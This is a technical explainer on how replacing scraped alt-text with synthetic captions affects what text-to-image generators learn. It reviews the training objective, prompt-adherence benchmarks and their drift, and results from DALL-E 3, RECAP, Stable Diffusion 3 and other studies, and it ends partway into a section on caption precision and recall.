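# Rewriting training captions and users' control over generative models

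## How does an image generator learn from captions?

A text-to-image generator makes pictures from written descriptions. Developers train it on many images, each paired with a text called the training caption, and from these pairs it learns which words go with which visual features. The text that a user later types is called the prompt. At first, nearly all training captions came from web pages. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build these generators, reports that since 2023 most text-to-image models have trained on synthetic captions, which another model, the captioner, writes from the image. Developers call this replacement recaptioning, and they hoped it would make generators do what users ask. How far it can do so depends on what the generator learns from captions during training.

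### What web captions contain

Most web captions are alt-text, which is written for people who cannot see the image, not to teach a machine what it shows. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3 generator, lists what alt-text tends to leave out: background objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the image. Some alt-text has nothing to do with the picture. The paper's examples include a bathtub captioned "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" and a quilt under an iron captioned "is he finished...just about!"

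*ELLA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that captions in part of LAION, a public collection of web images, average 9.8 words, of which only 0.7 are adjectives or adverbs. The captions therefore leave out most of the colours, sizes and materials in the pictures.

These gaps matter because of text conditioning, which means giving a generator text so that its output depends on that text. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that content omitted from a caption is still present in the pixels but never reaches the model as conditioning. If captions leave out the color of red mugs, for example, the generator may learn to draw the mugs well without learning to connect them with the word "red".

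### The training objective

An image generator uses two networks. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment, and a diffusion model uses those vectors as it turns random noise into an image. Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with texts. Later ones used the language model T5, and recent ones often use a large language model.

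The encoder can also lose information. CLIP's encoder accepts 77 tokens and drops the rest, so the generator learns nothing from the end of a long caption. Hu and colleagues froze the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.5, connected it to a language model through a small trainable adapter, and raised its score on a test of long prompts from 63.2 to 74.9 out of 100. They trained the adapter mostly on detailed synthetic captions, so the gain can't be attributed to the language model alone.

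Training the diffusion model is a guessing exercise. The training code takes an image, mixes it with random noise, and has the network predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image: Betker and colleagues, in their caption experiments, shrank 256-pixel images to a 32-by-32 grid. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\,t,\,\varepsilon}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\big\|^2\Big],\qquad x_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\varepsilon .$$

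In this formula, x is a training image, c is its caption, and t is the noise level. The noise ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and x_t is the noisy image, in which α_t scales the original image and σ_t scales the noise. The network ε_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, predicts the noise from the noisy image, the noise level and the encoded caption. The weight λ(t) sets how much each noise level counts, the double bars with the exponent give the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise, and 𝔼 is the average over image-caption pairs, noise levels and noise samples.

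In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) write an equivalent loss and explain what its minimum means. The average minimizes expected squared error, so the ideal network outputs 𝔼[ε | x_t, c], the mean of all the noise that could have led to the noisy image x_t from images with caption c.

That mean has a second meaning. The density of noisy images with caption c is p_t(x_t | c) = ∫ p(x | c) N(x_t; α_t x, σ_t² I) dx, where N is the normal distribution that the noising step produces and I is the identity matrix. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives

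$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c)=-\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid x_t,c].$$

So the noise prediction, up to a factor, points in the direction in which images with that caption become more probable. Statisticians call this direction the score, and the generator can use it to run the noising process backwards. If it starts from pure noise and follows the score in small enough steps, it ends with a sample from p(x | c), the distribution of images given the caption. Most leading systems now use flow matching, in which the network predicts the path from noise to image rather than the noise. The ideal prediction is still an average given the noisy image and the caption, and following it also produces a sample from p(x | c).

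An image generator that learned perfectly would respond to a caption with the kinds of image that had that caption in training, in the same proportions. Real networks also generalise. The encoder gives similar captions similar vectors, so a generator can respond to a prompt that no training image had as its caption.

Almost every system then strengthens the effect of the text with classifier-free guidance. During training the developers blank out some captions, so that the network also learns to denoise without any text. At generation time it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

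$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

The symbol ∅ stands for the blank caption. When w = 1, the sampler draws from the model's distribution of images for the prompt. Larger values make images that fit the prompt unusually well more likely, but reduce variety somewhat. Zeng and colleagues use a guidance scale of 12 in their controlled experiments.

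### Ten thousand mugs

A hypothetical collection of 10,000 mug images illustrates the implications for captions. In it, 30% of the mugs are red and 70% are white, the same proportions as in the larger collection it represents.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images of mugs, 3,000 of them red, and a random 5% of the captions name the colour correctly while the rest just say "mug". Of the 9,500 plain captions, 2,850 belong to red mugs, so the prompt "mug" produces a red one 30% of the time. The prompt "red mug" still works, since every image with that caption shows a red mug, but the model learns it from only 150 captions instead of the 3,000 it would have had if every caption named the colour.

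Now suppose that every caption names a colour and 10% name the wrong one. In every 100 images, the captions call 27 red mugs and 7 white mugs red. A perfect learner, sampled without guidance, then answers "red mug" with a red one only 27 times in 34, or 79%. "White mug" fares better, at 63 in 66 or 95%, because there are more white mugs to mislabel as red than red ones to mislabel as white. Na and colleagues give the general rule:

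$$p(x\mid\tilde y)=\sum_y p(y\mid\tilde y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

For a noisy label ỹ, a model learns a mixture of the images for each true label y, weighted by how often images labeled ỹ have the true label y.

Guidance can hide this kind of error. In an idealised version, it weights each image by p(x) · p(c | x)^w, where p(c | x) is the chance that an image like x receives caption c. Red mugs receive the caption "red mug" with probability 0.9 and white ones with probability 0.1, so raising w from 1 to 2 increases the share of red mugs from 79% to 97%. Real samplers only approximate this formula, but guidance still increases the share of correct images when captions are right more often than wrong.

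If no caption of a mug names its colour, the network can't learn from those captions how "red mug" differs from "mug", and guidance has no difference to amplify. The word "red" then helps only if the network learned it from other pictures, such as cars or apples, and applies it to mugs. A captioner that calls every orange mug red causes a similar problem. The prompt "red mug" can then produce orange mugs, and guidance can't separate the two colours because the captions describe both as red.

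When captions occasionally omit a visual feature, the model has fewer examples from which to learn how text relates to that feature, and a larger dataset can make up for the loss. Captions that always omit the feature or systematically misdescribe it limit what users can control through text, and adding images with the same caption flaws does not remove that limit.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on tiny images of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the models had never seen. They left the colour out of a growing share of the descriptions of red triangles. As that share rose, the models learned more slowly and their "blue triangles" shifted from blue to purple. When every description of a red triangle lacked its colour, the "blue triangles" came out red, because the models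 had learned red as part of the meaning of "triangle".

Here, however, even partial omission did harm beyond the loss of examples. With half of the descriptions masked, three of five runs failed after 2,000 training steps. The omissions all fell on one kind of object, and the test called for a new combination. Real captions are closer to this than to the 5% case, because people tend to mention what is unusual. If captions named a mug's colour only when it was red, "mug" on its own would come to mean a white one. Park and colleagues also found that exaggerating the colour signal in the input produced blue triangles in every run after about 1,000 steps. Those models had learned to draw a blue triangle before an ordinary prompt could produce one.

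To test the effect of wrong labels, Na and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Overall image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, rose from 1.92 to 2.07. To measure how well the images matched their labels, they trained a classifier on the generated images and tested it on real ones. Its score fell from 77.7 to 47.2, a problem that a developer who checked only image quality would have missed.

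### Adherence and fine control

The probability p(x | c) describes prompt adherence for one caption at a time, meaning how fully an output contains what the prompt states. Users often also want fine control, the ability to set one detail through the prompt reliably and without changing the others.

Given the prompt "a red mug on a wooden table" and then "a blue mug on a wooden table", a generator could return a correct picture each time and still change the shape of the mug, the grain of the table and the camera angle. It would have perfect adherence to the prompts but poor fine control. Park and colleagues define the ability to alter a concept as producing a sample that differs in that concept and matches in all others. Chen and colleagues show a practical version with structured captions, which divide a description into named fields. When they edit one field, such as an object's material,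 and regenerate the image, much of the remaining composition stays in place.

Users can't control a generator through prompts unless it follows them. If it can't distinguish "a brown dog and a black cat" from "a black dog and a brown cat", users can't choose between the two. But the standard measures of prompt adherence score one image against one prompt, so they give only indirect evidence of how finely users can control the output.

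### How researchers measure adherence

The oldest measure in common use is the CLIP score. CLIP converts the image into a vector z_i and the text into a vector z_t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$C(z_i,z_t)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_t}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_t\|}.$$

The CLIP score takes little compute and works on any prompt, and Betker and colleagues used it to compare generators trained on different captions. But CLIP is poor at counting and at matching attributes to objects, so an image with the colours swapped can score nearly as well as a correct one. *SelfEval* (2023) adds that the score is biased when the generator itself uses CLIP's text encoder, as many older ones do.

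Question-answering judges break the prompt into parts. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn a prompt such as "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" into questions with known answers, such as "Is this a dog?", "Is the dog wet or dry?" and "Is there an ocean?" A second language model filters out unreliable questions. A vision model answers the rest from the generated image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. TIFA's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the CLIP score. VQAScore, a simpler variant, uses a single question about whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the probability that a vision model assigns to "Yes".

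Such a score can be no more reliable than the model that answers the questions. In 2023 Betker and colleagues found that GPT-V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, did no better than chance on prompts that involved counting. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) checked newer judges against 1,810 hand-labelled questions and found that the weaker ones are biased towards "yes", which inflates the generator's score. The score also tends to miss things the generator adds to the picture. Betker and colleagues told their judge to ignore any object that the caption did not mention, which is reasonable for measuring adherence but leaves out much of what a user might dislike.

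*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces open questions with object detection. Its 553 prompts follow six short templates, covering one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. A detector finds the objects, simple geometry checks their positions, and CLIP classifies their colours. An image passes only if it gets everything in the prompt right. On release, the verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between annotators. But the prompts cover only 80 kinds of object, and the detector is less reliable on overlapping objects and clip art.

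DPG-Bench, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *ELLA*, tests long prompts. GPT-4 wrote its 1,065 descriptions, which average 67 words, and people verified them. A vision model, mPLUG-large, answers a set of linked questions about each of four images per prompt, and the benchmark averages the answers within each prompt and then across prompts. Averaging gives partial credit, so an image that gets nine details right and one wrong scores well even if the wrong one was the one that mattered. The prompts also read much like synthetic captions, which probably favours generators trained on such captions. Zeng and colleagues found that scores can depend heavily on the choice of test. Their models did well on DPG-Bench, yet one trained only on long captions scored 0.17 out of 1 on GenEval's short prompts, and 0.73 once a language model had expanded those prompts into paragraphs.

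Human comparison remains the reference point for all of these. Betker and colleagues showed raters two images from the same caption and asked which matched the caption better, which they preferred, or which contained more coherent objects. They hid the caption for the last two questions so that raters would not confuse style and realism with adherence. Studies that ask only for an overall preference mix the three. Human ratings are also expensive, and a pairwise result shows only which generator did better, not whether either followed the prompt. The way researchers collect ratings also matters. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* that an automatic metric can look better in one evaluation setting and worse in another.

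### How a benchmark goes out of date

An automatic test can also be accurate when it is released and wrong a few years later. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human annotations of images that eight generators had made from the original GenEval prompts, and compared them with GenEval's scores. The table gives some of their results for unmodified prompts, in percent.

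| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the oldest generator, GenEval's score and the human score nearly agree. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model from 2025, they differ by 17.7 points. GenEval scores it below Bagel, while people score it five points above. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval's detector was trained on a fixed set of photographs, and as generators began to produce different-looking images, it wrongly rejected more and more correct ones. *EPIC* (2026) later reported that GPT-5.5 judged 190 of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong to be correct. That audit covered only images GenEval had rejected, so it could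 not have caught any that GenEval had wrongly passed.

Drift also hid that GenEval had become too easy. Human judges gave each of the four newest generators a score of about 95% or more when a language model expanded the prompts first. Developers still report GenEval scores. In a table in *Mage-Flow* (2026), GPT-Image-1, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and several others all score between 0.82 and 0.87, a range much smaller than the measurement error Kamath and colleagues found.

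The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, where an element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. Human annotators found that the best generator, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Most of this gap arises because one wrong element is enough to fail a prompt. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the prompts would be entirely right. Users who ask for many things at once can therefore expect some errors even from a generator that gets most details right. Counting, spatial relations and verbs such as "chasing" caused the most trouble. These figures describe the generators of 2025, and harder tests, such as *GenOlympiad* (2026), have since appeared for newer ones.

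To score GenEval 2 automatically, Kamath and colleagues ask a vision model one question per element and take the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers, so a single failure pulls down the whole score. They also tested whether question-answering judges drift, using three vision models released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore, each judge's scores matched human judgments well for older generators and less well for generators released after the judge. Asking one question per element reduced this drift, but they expect this method could also drift over a longer period.

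The scores also contain random error. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that with one image per prompt, a geometric-mean score of this kind varies by about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and that averaging four images per prompt halves the variation. Papers have typically reported gains of 2 to 3 points on the original GenEval.

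## What changed when scraped captions were replaced with synthetic ones?

Developers who retrained a generator on synthetic captions usually got one that followed prompts better. The size of the improvement depended heavily on whether a person or a captioning model had written the test prompts. Several of the best results came from keeping some of the scraped text. The best-known experiment is the one OpenAI published with DALL-E 3 in 2023.

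### The DALL-E 3 experiment

Betker and colleagues first built a captioner by giving a language model CLIP's compressed representation of an image as an extra input and training it on images paired with their scraped captions. It captioned images well but left out the same details as the scraped captions.

To change this, the researchers fine-tuned the captioning model twice, each time training it further on a small set of chosen examples. One set described only the main subject of each image, and the resulting model wrote "short synthetic captions". The other set also described the surroundings, background, visible writing, style and colour, and the resulting model wrote "descriptive synthetic captions". For the bathtub image whose alt-text was a plumbing shop's advertisement, the short caption is "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The descriptive caption runs to several sentences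 and mentions three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant.

They then trained three identical generators on the same images. One used only scraped captions, another used 95% short synthetic captions, and the third used 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Each trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images, or about a billion images counting repeats. Because only the captions differed, differences between the finished models should come from the captions or from chance.

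Each model generated 50,000 images from captions in a separate evaluation set, and the researchers computed the average CLIP score, multiplied by 100. They did this once with scraped captions as prompts and once with descriptive synthetic captions.

With scraped captions as prompts, both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the model trained on scraped ones. The chart's vertical axis runs only from 25.8 to 27.2 and also covers each model's improvement during training, so the gap was probably a point or less. With descriptive prompts, the models trained on synthetic captions scored clearly higher, on an axis from 31.0 to 33.5. All three models scored higher on descriptive prompts than on scraped ones, including the model never trained on such text. Changing the prompts therefore affected the score more than changing the training captions did.

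Betker and colleagues concluded that synthetic captions have "no downside", but CLIP scores cannot establish this because they are unreliable for counting and colours. An average over 50,000 images would also barely change if the generator could no longer draw rare things by name.

### How much scraped text to keep

The two models trained on synthetic captions still had 5% scraped captions in their training data because a captioner's output has patterns that are hard to spot. Its captions may all end with a full stop, start with "a" or "an", or be of similar length. A generator trained only on such text can depend on those patterns and do badly on prompts that lack them. Scraped captions, which people wrote, add some variety.

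To find the best proportion, the researchers trained four more models with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. They abandoned the 65% model midway because it was far behind on every evaluation. Among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher CLIP score. This is a little surprising, since the test prompts were scraped captions and the best model was trained on the smallest share of those.

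However, the differences were small, since the chart runs only from 29.1 to 29.8. The experiment didn't include a model trained on 100% synthetic captions, so it can't show whether the last 5% of scraped text helped. A model trained on 95% descriptive captions and tested on scraped ones scores above 29 in this chart but around 27 or less in the earlier one. Betker and colleagues don't explain the difference, so only scores within the same chart are comparable.

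### The comparison with other generators

DALL-E 3 itself was trained with 95% synthetic captions, and it outperformed the other models by much wider margins. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, GPT-V judged 70.4% of its images correct, against 49.0% for OpenAI's earlier DALL-E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. When GPT-4 expanded the prompts first, the scores rose to 81.0%, 52.4% and 51.1%. Human raters also preferred DALL-E 3 for prompt adherence, style and coherence.

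DALL-E 3's results don't measure the effect of recaptioning alone, because the model is a scaled-up version of the one in the caption experiments and has several other improvements that the paper doesn't describe. Betker and colleagues warn in a footnote against attributing the results simply to synthetic captions, and explain that they lacked the time and computing power to test each change separately. The evidence about captions comes from the smaller set of gains in the caption experiments, where the models were identical except for their training captions.

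### Testing a generator on its own captioner's prose

The marked gain in that experiment was measured on prompts written by the same captioner that had labelled the training images. The generator trained on those captions had already been fitted to their length, vocabulary and phrasing, while the one trained on scraped captions had not. Some of the gain may therefore come from the match in style, which would not help a user who writes differently.

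A larger project lets us estimate how much the choice of prompts matters. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) built a captioner from open models and used it to recaption about 1.3 billion web images. The average caption grew from about 10 tokens to 49. They trained small generators on different mixtures of old and new captions, then tested each one with two sets of prompts describing the same everyday photographs from the COCO collection. People had written the first set, using one sentence per caption, and the Li team's captioner wrote the second.

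| Original captions in training | CLIP score, human prompts | FID, human prompts | CLIP score, captioner's prompts | FID, captioner's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28.9 | 32.5 | 29.3 | 36.2 |
| 50% | 29.3 | 35.3 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| 15% | 29.9 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| 0% | 29.2 | 37.6 | 32.5 | 27.8 |

Replacing every training caption with a synthetic one raised the CLIP score by 3.2 points and improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) by 8.4 when the test used the captioner's prompts. With human prompts, the same change raised the CLIP score by only 0.3 and made FID worse by 5.1. A developer who tested only with the captioner's prompts would have found a CLIP gain about ten times as large as the one people writing short captions would get.

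Li and colleagues suggest that the generator adapts to informative prompts and needs similar ones to perform at its best. The gain on those prompts isn't just an oddity of the CLIP score, because GPT-4V's average rating of the images also rose, from 1.40 to 2.53 on a five-point scale. The largest gain, from 19.9 to 28.3, came from a version of CLIP that the team had trained on its own synthetic captions. This is the least independent measure, because the same captioner produced the training captions for both that CLIP and the generator.

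The captioner's prompts contain more detail than the human ones and also read like the training captions. These results don't separate the effects of those two differences. Detailed prompts from people, or from an unrelated captioner, would be a better test.

### Two causes of the gain

A Google experiment, reported in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to separating them, and it used only prompts that the captioner had not written. For their method, RECAP, the team asked people to describe 100 images, each once in a short sentence and once in one or two detailed sentences. They fine-tuned PaLI, an existing captioner, on these descriptions so that it could write in either style on request. PaLI then recaptioned 10 million photographs from LAION, and the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these recaptioned photographs for another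 250,000 steps.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy of Stable Diffusion for the same number of extra steps on the same photographs, but with the original alt-text. If the extra training or the choice of photographs had caused the improvement, this copy would have improved too.

| Captions in the extra training | FID | Requested objects present (%) | Counting error | Position score |
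|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.87 | 80.80 | 1.44 | 57.60 |
| Alt-text | 17.53 | 80.85 | 1.47 | 57.40 |
| Short synthetic | 14.85 | 81.95 | 1.43 | 60.00 |
| Long synthetic | 15.61 | 86.16 | 1.32 | 63.27 |
| Half short, half long | 14.84 | 86.17 | 1.32 | 62.42 |

The alt-text copy barely changed, while the copies trained on synthetic captions improved. Segalis and colleagues also showed raters four images for each of 200 COCO prompts and asked them to select only those that strictly followed the prompt and had no major deformities. Raters accepted 29.3% of the images from the original model, 33.4% from the alt-text copy and 48.1% from RECAP. On DrawBench, they accepted 15.6%, 13.2% and 22.1%, respectively.

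The paper's headline 64% improvement compares RECAP with the original model on COCO. The improvement is 44% against the alt-text control, which is the fairer comparison. The human tests used a version trained for a million steps. Because raters rejected deformed images, the percentages reflect image quality as well as prompt adherence.

Segalis and colleagues thought synthetic captions might help because they resemble the prompts people write and give the generator more information about each image. To measure the resemblance, they calculated the distance between each set of captions and COCO's captions using CLIP vectors. Alt-text was 0.45 away, the long synthetic captions 0.24 and the short ones 0.18. Human raters also scored how faithfully and completely the captions described their images on a scale from 1 to 5. Alt-text got 2.9, the short captions 3.58 and the long ones 4.3.

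The short captions, which were closest to COCO's, produced almost all of the gain in FID but did little for objects or counting. The long captions produced nearly all of the gain in objects and counting. Resemblance to the test prompts can't explain this advantage, since they resembled those prompts less. The generator must have learned something from the detail in the long captions that it could use when a prompt was short.

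The separation isn't complete, because both kinds of synthetic caption were closer to COCO's than alt-text was, and both described the images better. But another test supports the same conclusion. When Segalis and colleagues trained only the text encoder, FID improved to 14.60, but the share of requested objects that appeared in the images rose only to 82.04%. When they trained only the image network, FID was worse, at 15.49, but the share of objects was higher, at 84.04%. They believe that the encoder mostly adapts to the style of the text, while the image network mostly learns what the text refers to.

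Given the prompt "A pizza near a pineapple", for example, the original model put the pineapple on the pizza, where it usually appears in pictures of pizza. RECAP put it next to the pizza. The original model also tended to mix up the colours in "A red bench and a yellow clock".

### Gains on prompts from people

Stable Diffusion 3 supplies another comparison in which the captioner didn't write the prompts. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes two smaller models trained for 250,000 steps each. One used only the original captions. The other used an even mix of originals and synthetic captions from CogVLM, a publicly available vision-language model. GenEval's short template prompts gave these success rates, in percent:

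| Type of prompt | Original captions | Half synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.00 | 93.75 |
| Two objects | 41.41 | 52.53 |
| Counting | 33.44 | 41.56 |
| Colour of one object | 71.54 | 68.09 |
| Position | 6.50 | 18.00 |
| Two objects with different colours | 11.75 | 24.75 |
| Overall | 43.27 | 49.78 |

Synthetic captions improved results on prompts for several objects or for a relation between them. On prompts for a single object, with or without a colour, they did not improve results and may have slightly worsened them. This pattern is consistent with alt-text seldom giving numbers or positions. Even with the new captions, the generator failed on more than four in five prompts that specified a position.

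Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon (2024) found a similar pattern with other tests in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained the same network on 250 million images, once with only alt-text and once with synthetic captions replacing it half of the time. With synthetic captions, the score on TIFA, the question-answering test, rose from 0.810 to 0.835, and the score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, rose from 0.345 to 0.524. FID got slightly worse, from 17.9 to 18.9, and the CLIP score hardly moved, from 0.269 to 0.270. Since CLIP scores can miss improvements that show up in other tests, the slight gains in OpenAI's test on scraped captions may understate how much its generators had improved.

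Other methods can also produce gains of this size. *MIRO* (2025) describes a generator that, during training, also receives each image's scores from several reward models, which rate qualities such as beauty and fit to the text. Without synthetic captions, it did about as well on GenEval as a standard generator trained with them, and scoring the images took much less computing than recaptioning them. Combining the two methods raised the GenEval score from 57 to 68, so the captions added something that the reward scores did not.

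### Can synthetic captions replace alt-text completely?

The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 kept half of the original captions because they feared that the generator would forget concepts the captioner didn't know. They didn't test this with a model trained only on synthetic captions. Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple ran such a test in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). They built a captioner that writes in several formats, including short captions of 10 to 15 tokens, which make about 2.5 claims about the image, and descriptive ones of 40 to 60 tokens, which make about 8. They then trained generators of the Stable Diffusion 3 type on different combinations of captions. The table also gives results on DSG, another question-answering benchmark.

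| Training captions | GenEval overall | GenEval, two objects | GenEval, counting | DSG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 62.3 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 72.4 | 13.6 |
| Short synthetic | 66.1 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 13.1 |
| Short synthetic and alt-text | 65.5 | 84.4 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 13.1 |
| Descriptive synthetic | 59.1 | 60.2 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 14.8 |
| Descriptive synthetic and alt-text | 67.4 | 84.2 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 14.0 |

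Descriptive captions alone did worse than alt-text on GenEval, mostly because the generator failed many more of the two-object prompts. Using both gave the best result. (The paper's text gives the alt-text score as 58.8, but the categories in its table average 62.3.) In a separate test of proportions, GenEval scores peaked when half of the captions were descriptive, while DSG scores kept rising as that share increased further.

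Lai and colleagues attribute the value of alt-text to its diversity. In a sample of 17,500 images, it named more distinct entities than any of the synthetic formats. That may matter a great deal to users, but it probably doesn't explain the GenEval result, because GenEval's prompts name only everyday objects. Short synthetic captions also did about as well on GenEval without alt-text as with it. A likelier explanation is that GenEval's prompts are short, and alt-text trained the generator on some short text. Short synthetic captions can do the same, as they did in RECAP, whose best mixture contained no alt-text.

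Replacing alt-text entirely with synthetic captions made CLIP much worse at classifying images. In a standard test, CLIP sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes by matching each photograph to a class name. In Apple's experiments, CLIP got 65.7% right when trained on alt-text, 49.1% when trained only on short synthetic captions, and 27.3% when trained only on descriptive synthetic captions. Adding alt-text to either kind of synthetic caption restored the score to about 66%. Training on both short synthetic captions and alt-text also made CLIP better at finding the right image for a caption, raising its success rate on the COCO dataset from 37.0% with alt-text alone to 48.1%.

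Li, Tu and colleagues recaptioned 1.3 billion images and saw the same sharp drop. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.7% with the original captions to 36.0% with only synthetic ones. Using the originals just 10% of the time raised it to 58.4%, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

One of their example images has the alt-text "Western Kingbird", while its synthetic caption describes a small, gray and yellow bird on a branch. The synthetic caption includes far more visible detail but omits the species name, so CLIP can learn from it what such a bird looks like but not what people call it. Lai and colleagues found support for this when they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features, which removes the need to match names. The model trained on descriptive captions then reached 75.7%, close to the alt-text model's 78.3%. They suspect that the difference in length between the descriptive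 captions and the short test phrases also contributed to the collapse.

Generators can lose names in the same way, but GenEval would not detect the loss because its prompts use common objects, not particular species such as kingbirds. The finding that a generator can do well on GenEval without alt-text therefore applies to common objects. A user who wants a particular species, building or car model may still depend on the scraped text.

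### Practice in 2026

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the industry has standardised on vision-language models to write dense, structured captions. Developers still disagree about what to do with the scraped text.

Some projects discard the scraped captions. *GPIC* (2026), a public collection of 100 million images, has only synthetic captions, because alt-text was often missing, inaccurate or only loosely related to the image. The captions come in four forms, from lists of keywords to long descriptions, and 90% are short or medium. A small open model captioned the whole collection in about 1,500 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly 18 images per second on each GPU. Zeng and colleagues by default train only on long synthetic captions.

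Others give the scraped text to the captioner. The pipeline in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) measures how well each scraped caption matches its image, then keeps the captions that match well and replaces those that match badly. For those in between, it gives the captioner both the image and the old text, so that the new caption can add visual detail without losing names. The kingbird's caption could then keep the species name and gain the yellow feathers. Apple's researchers had tried a similar fusion when training CLIP and found that it worked less well than mixing alt-text with synthetic captions, but they didn't report testing it on generators. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to keep such information, using "knowledge captions" that add background facts about the image.

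*Cosmos 3* (2026) also changed the format, replacing free prose with structured captions in JSON, a machine-readable text format. The fixed fields are meant to stop the captioner from skipping details such as lighting, camera angle or visible writing. The captioner also examines the four quarters of the image and its centre separately, which helps when there are several subjects.

Alibaba's Wan Team combines most of these approaches. The training data in *Wan-Image* (2026) contain raw captions, natural-language captions and structured JSON captions. The raw captions include alt-text, users' tags, page titles and pieces of the surrounding article, and the team leaves them noisy and uncurated. Vision-language models write the natural-language captions at several lengths, from a brief phrase to a detailed paragraph. The team wants the generator to follow prompts with very different amounts of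 detail.

For the JSON captions, the system first sorts each image into one of five classes: photographs, other pictures, images dominated by text, charts, and compositions of several images. Each class uses its own subset of 25 attributes, such as lighting for photographs and axes for charts. If a field is missing or wrong, the team can correct it without rewriting the rest of the caption. Another model then turns the completed fields into ordinary prose, which gives the generator the same details in a form closer to what a person might type.

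## Which of the captioner's mistakes reach the generator?

These pipelines all depend on the captioner being right. A developer chooses a captioner, writes an instruction for it, perhaps crops the images, has the captioner write one or more captions for each image, and may then filter the results. The generator trains on any false claims that remain, and nothing in the training objective marks them as false.

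### Two faults in DALL-E 3

Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". They blame the captioner, which was also unreliable at stating where objects were. DALL-E 3 had trouble with particular plants and birds too. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner often invented a genus and species, even when the correct name was written on the drawing. Given a picture of a bird, it invented a species or didn't name one.

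In both cases the researchers observed a weakness in the captions and a matching weakness in the generator, and inferred that the first caused the second. They report no test of either link. Testing one would mean training a second generator on the same images with corrected captions and checking whether the fault went away. Other researchers have since retrained generators on captions that state positions, but the explanation for the species errors is still an inference.

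The captioner's mistakes in naming plants could plausibly have reached the generator. Some of the scraped captions in DALL-E 3's training data presumably named plants correctly, but if the captioner gave the same names to other flowers, those false examples may have weakened what the generator learned from the correct ones.

But some of a generator's weaknesses have causes other than its captions. Betker and colleagues took special care that DALL-E 3's captioner included prominent words visible in an image, yet the generator still added and dropped letters when it drew text. They suspect the T5 text encoder, which represents whole words rather than letters. The trouble with placement could also be partly due to something other than the captions.

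### False claims and missing ones

A captioner can state something false or leave something out. Caption precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true of the image, and caption recall is the share of the image's content that the caption states. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) varied the two separately to see which matters more for a generator.

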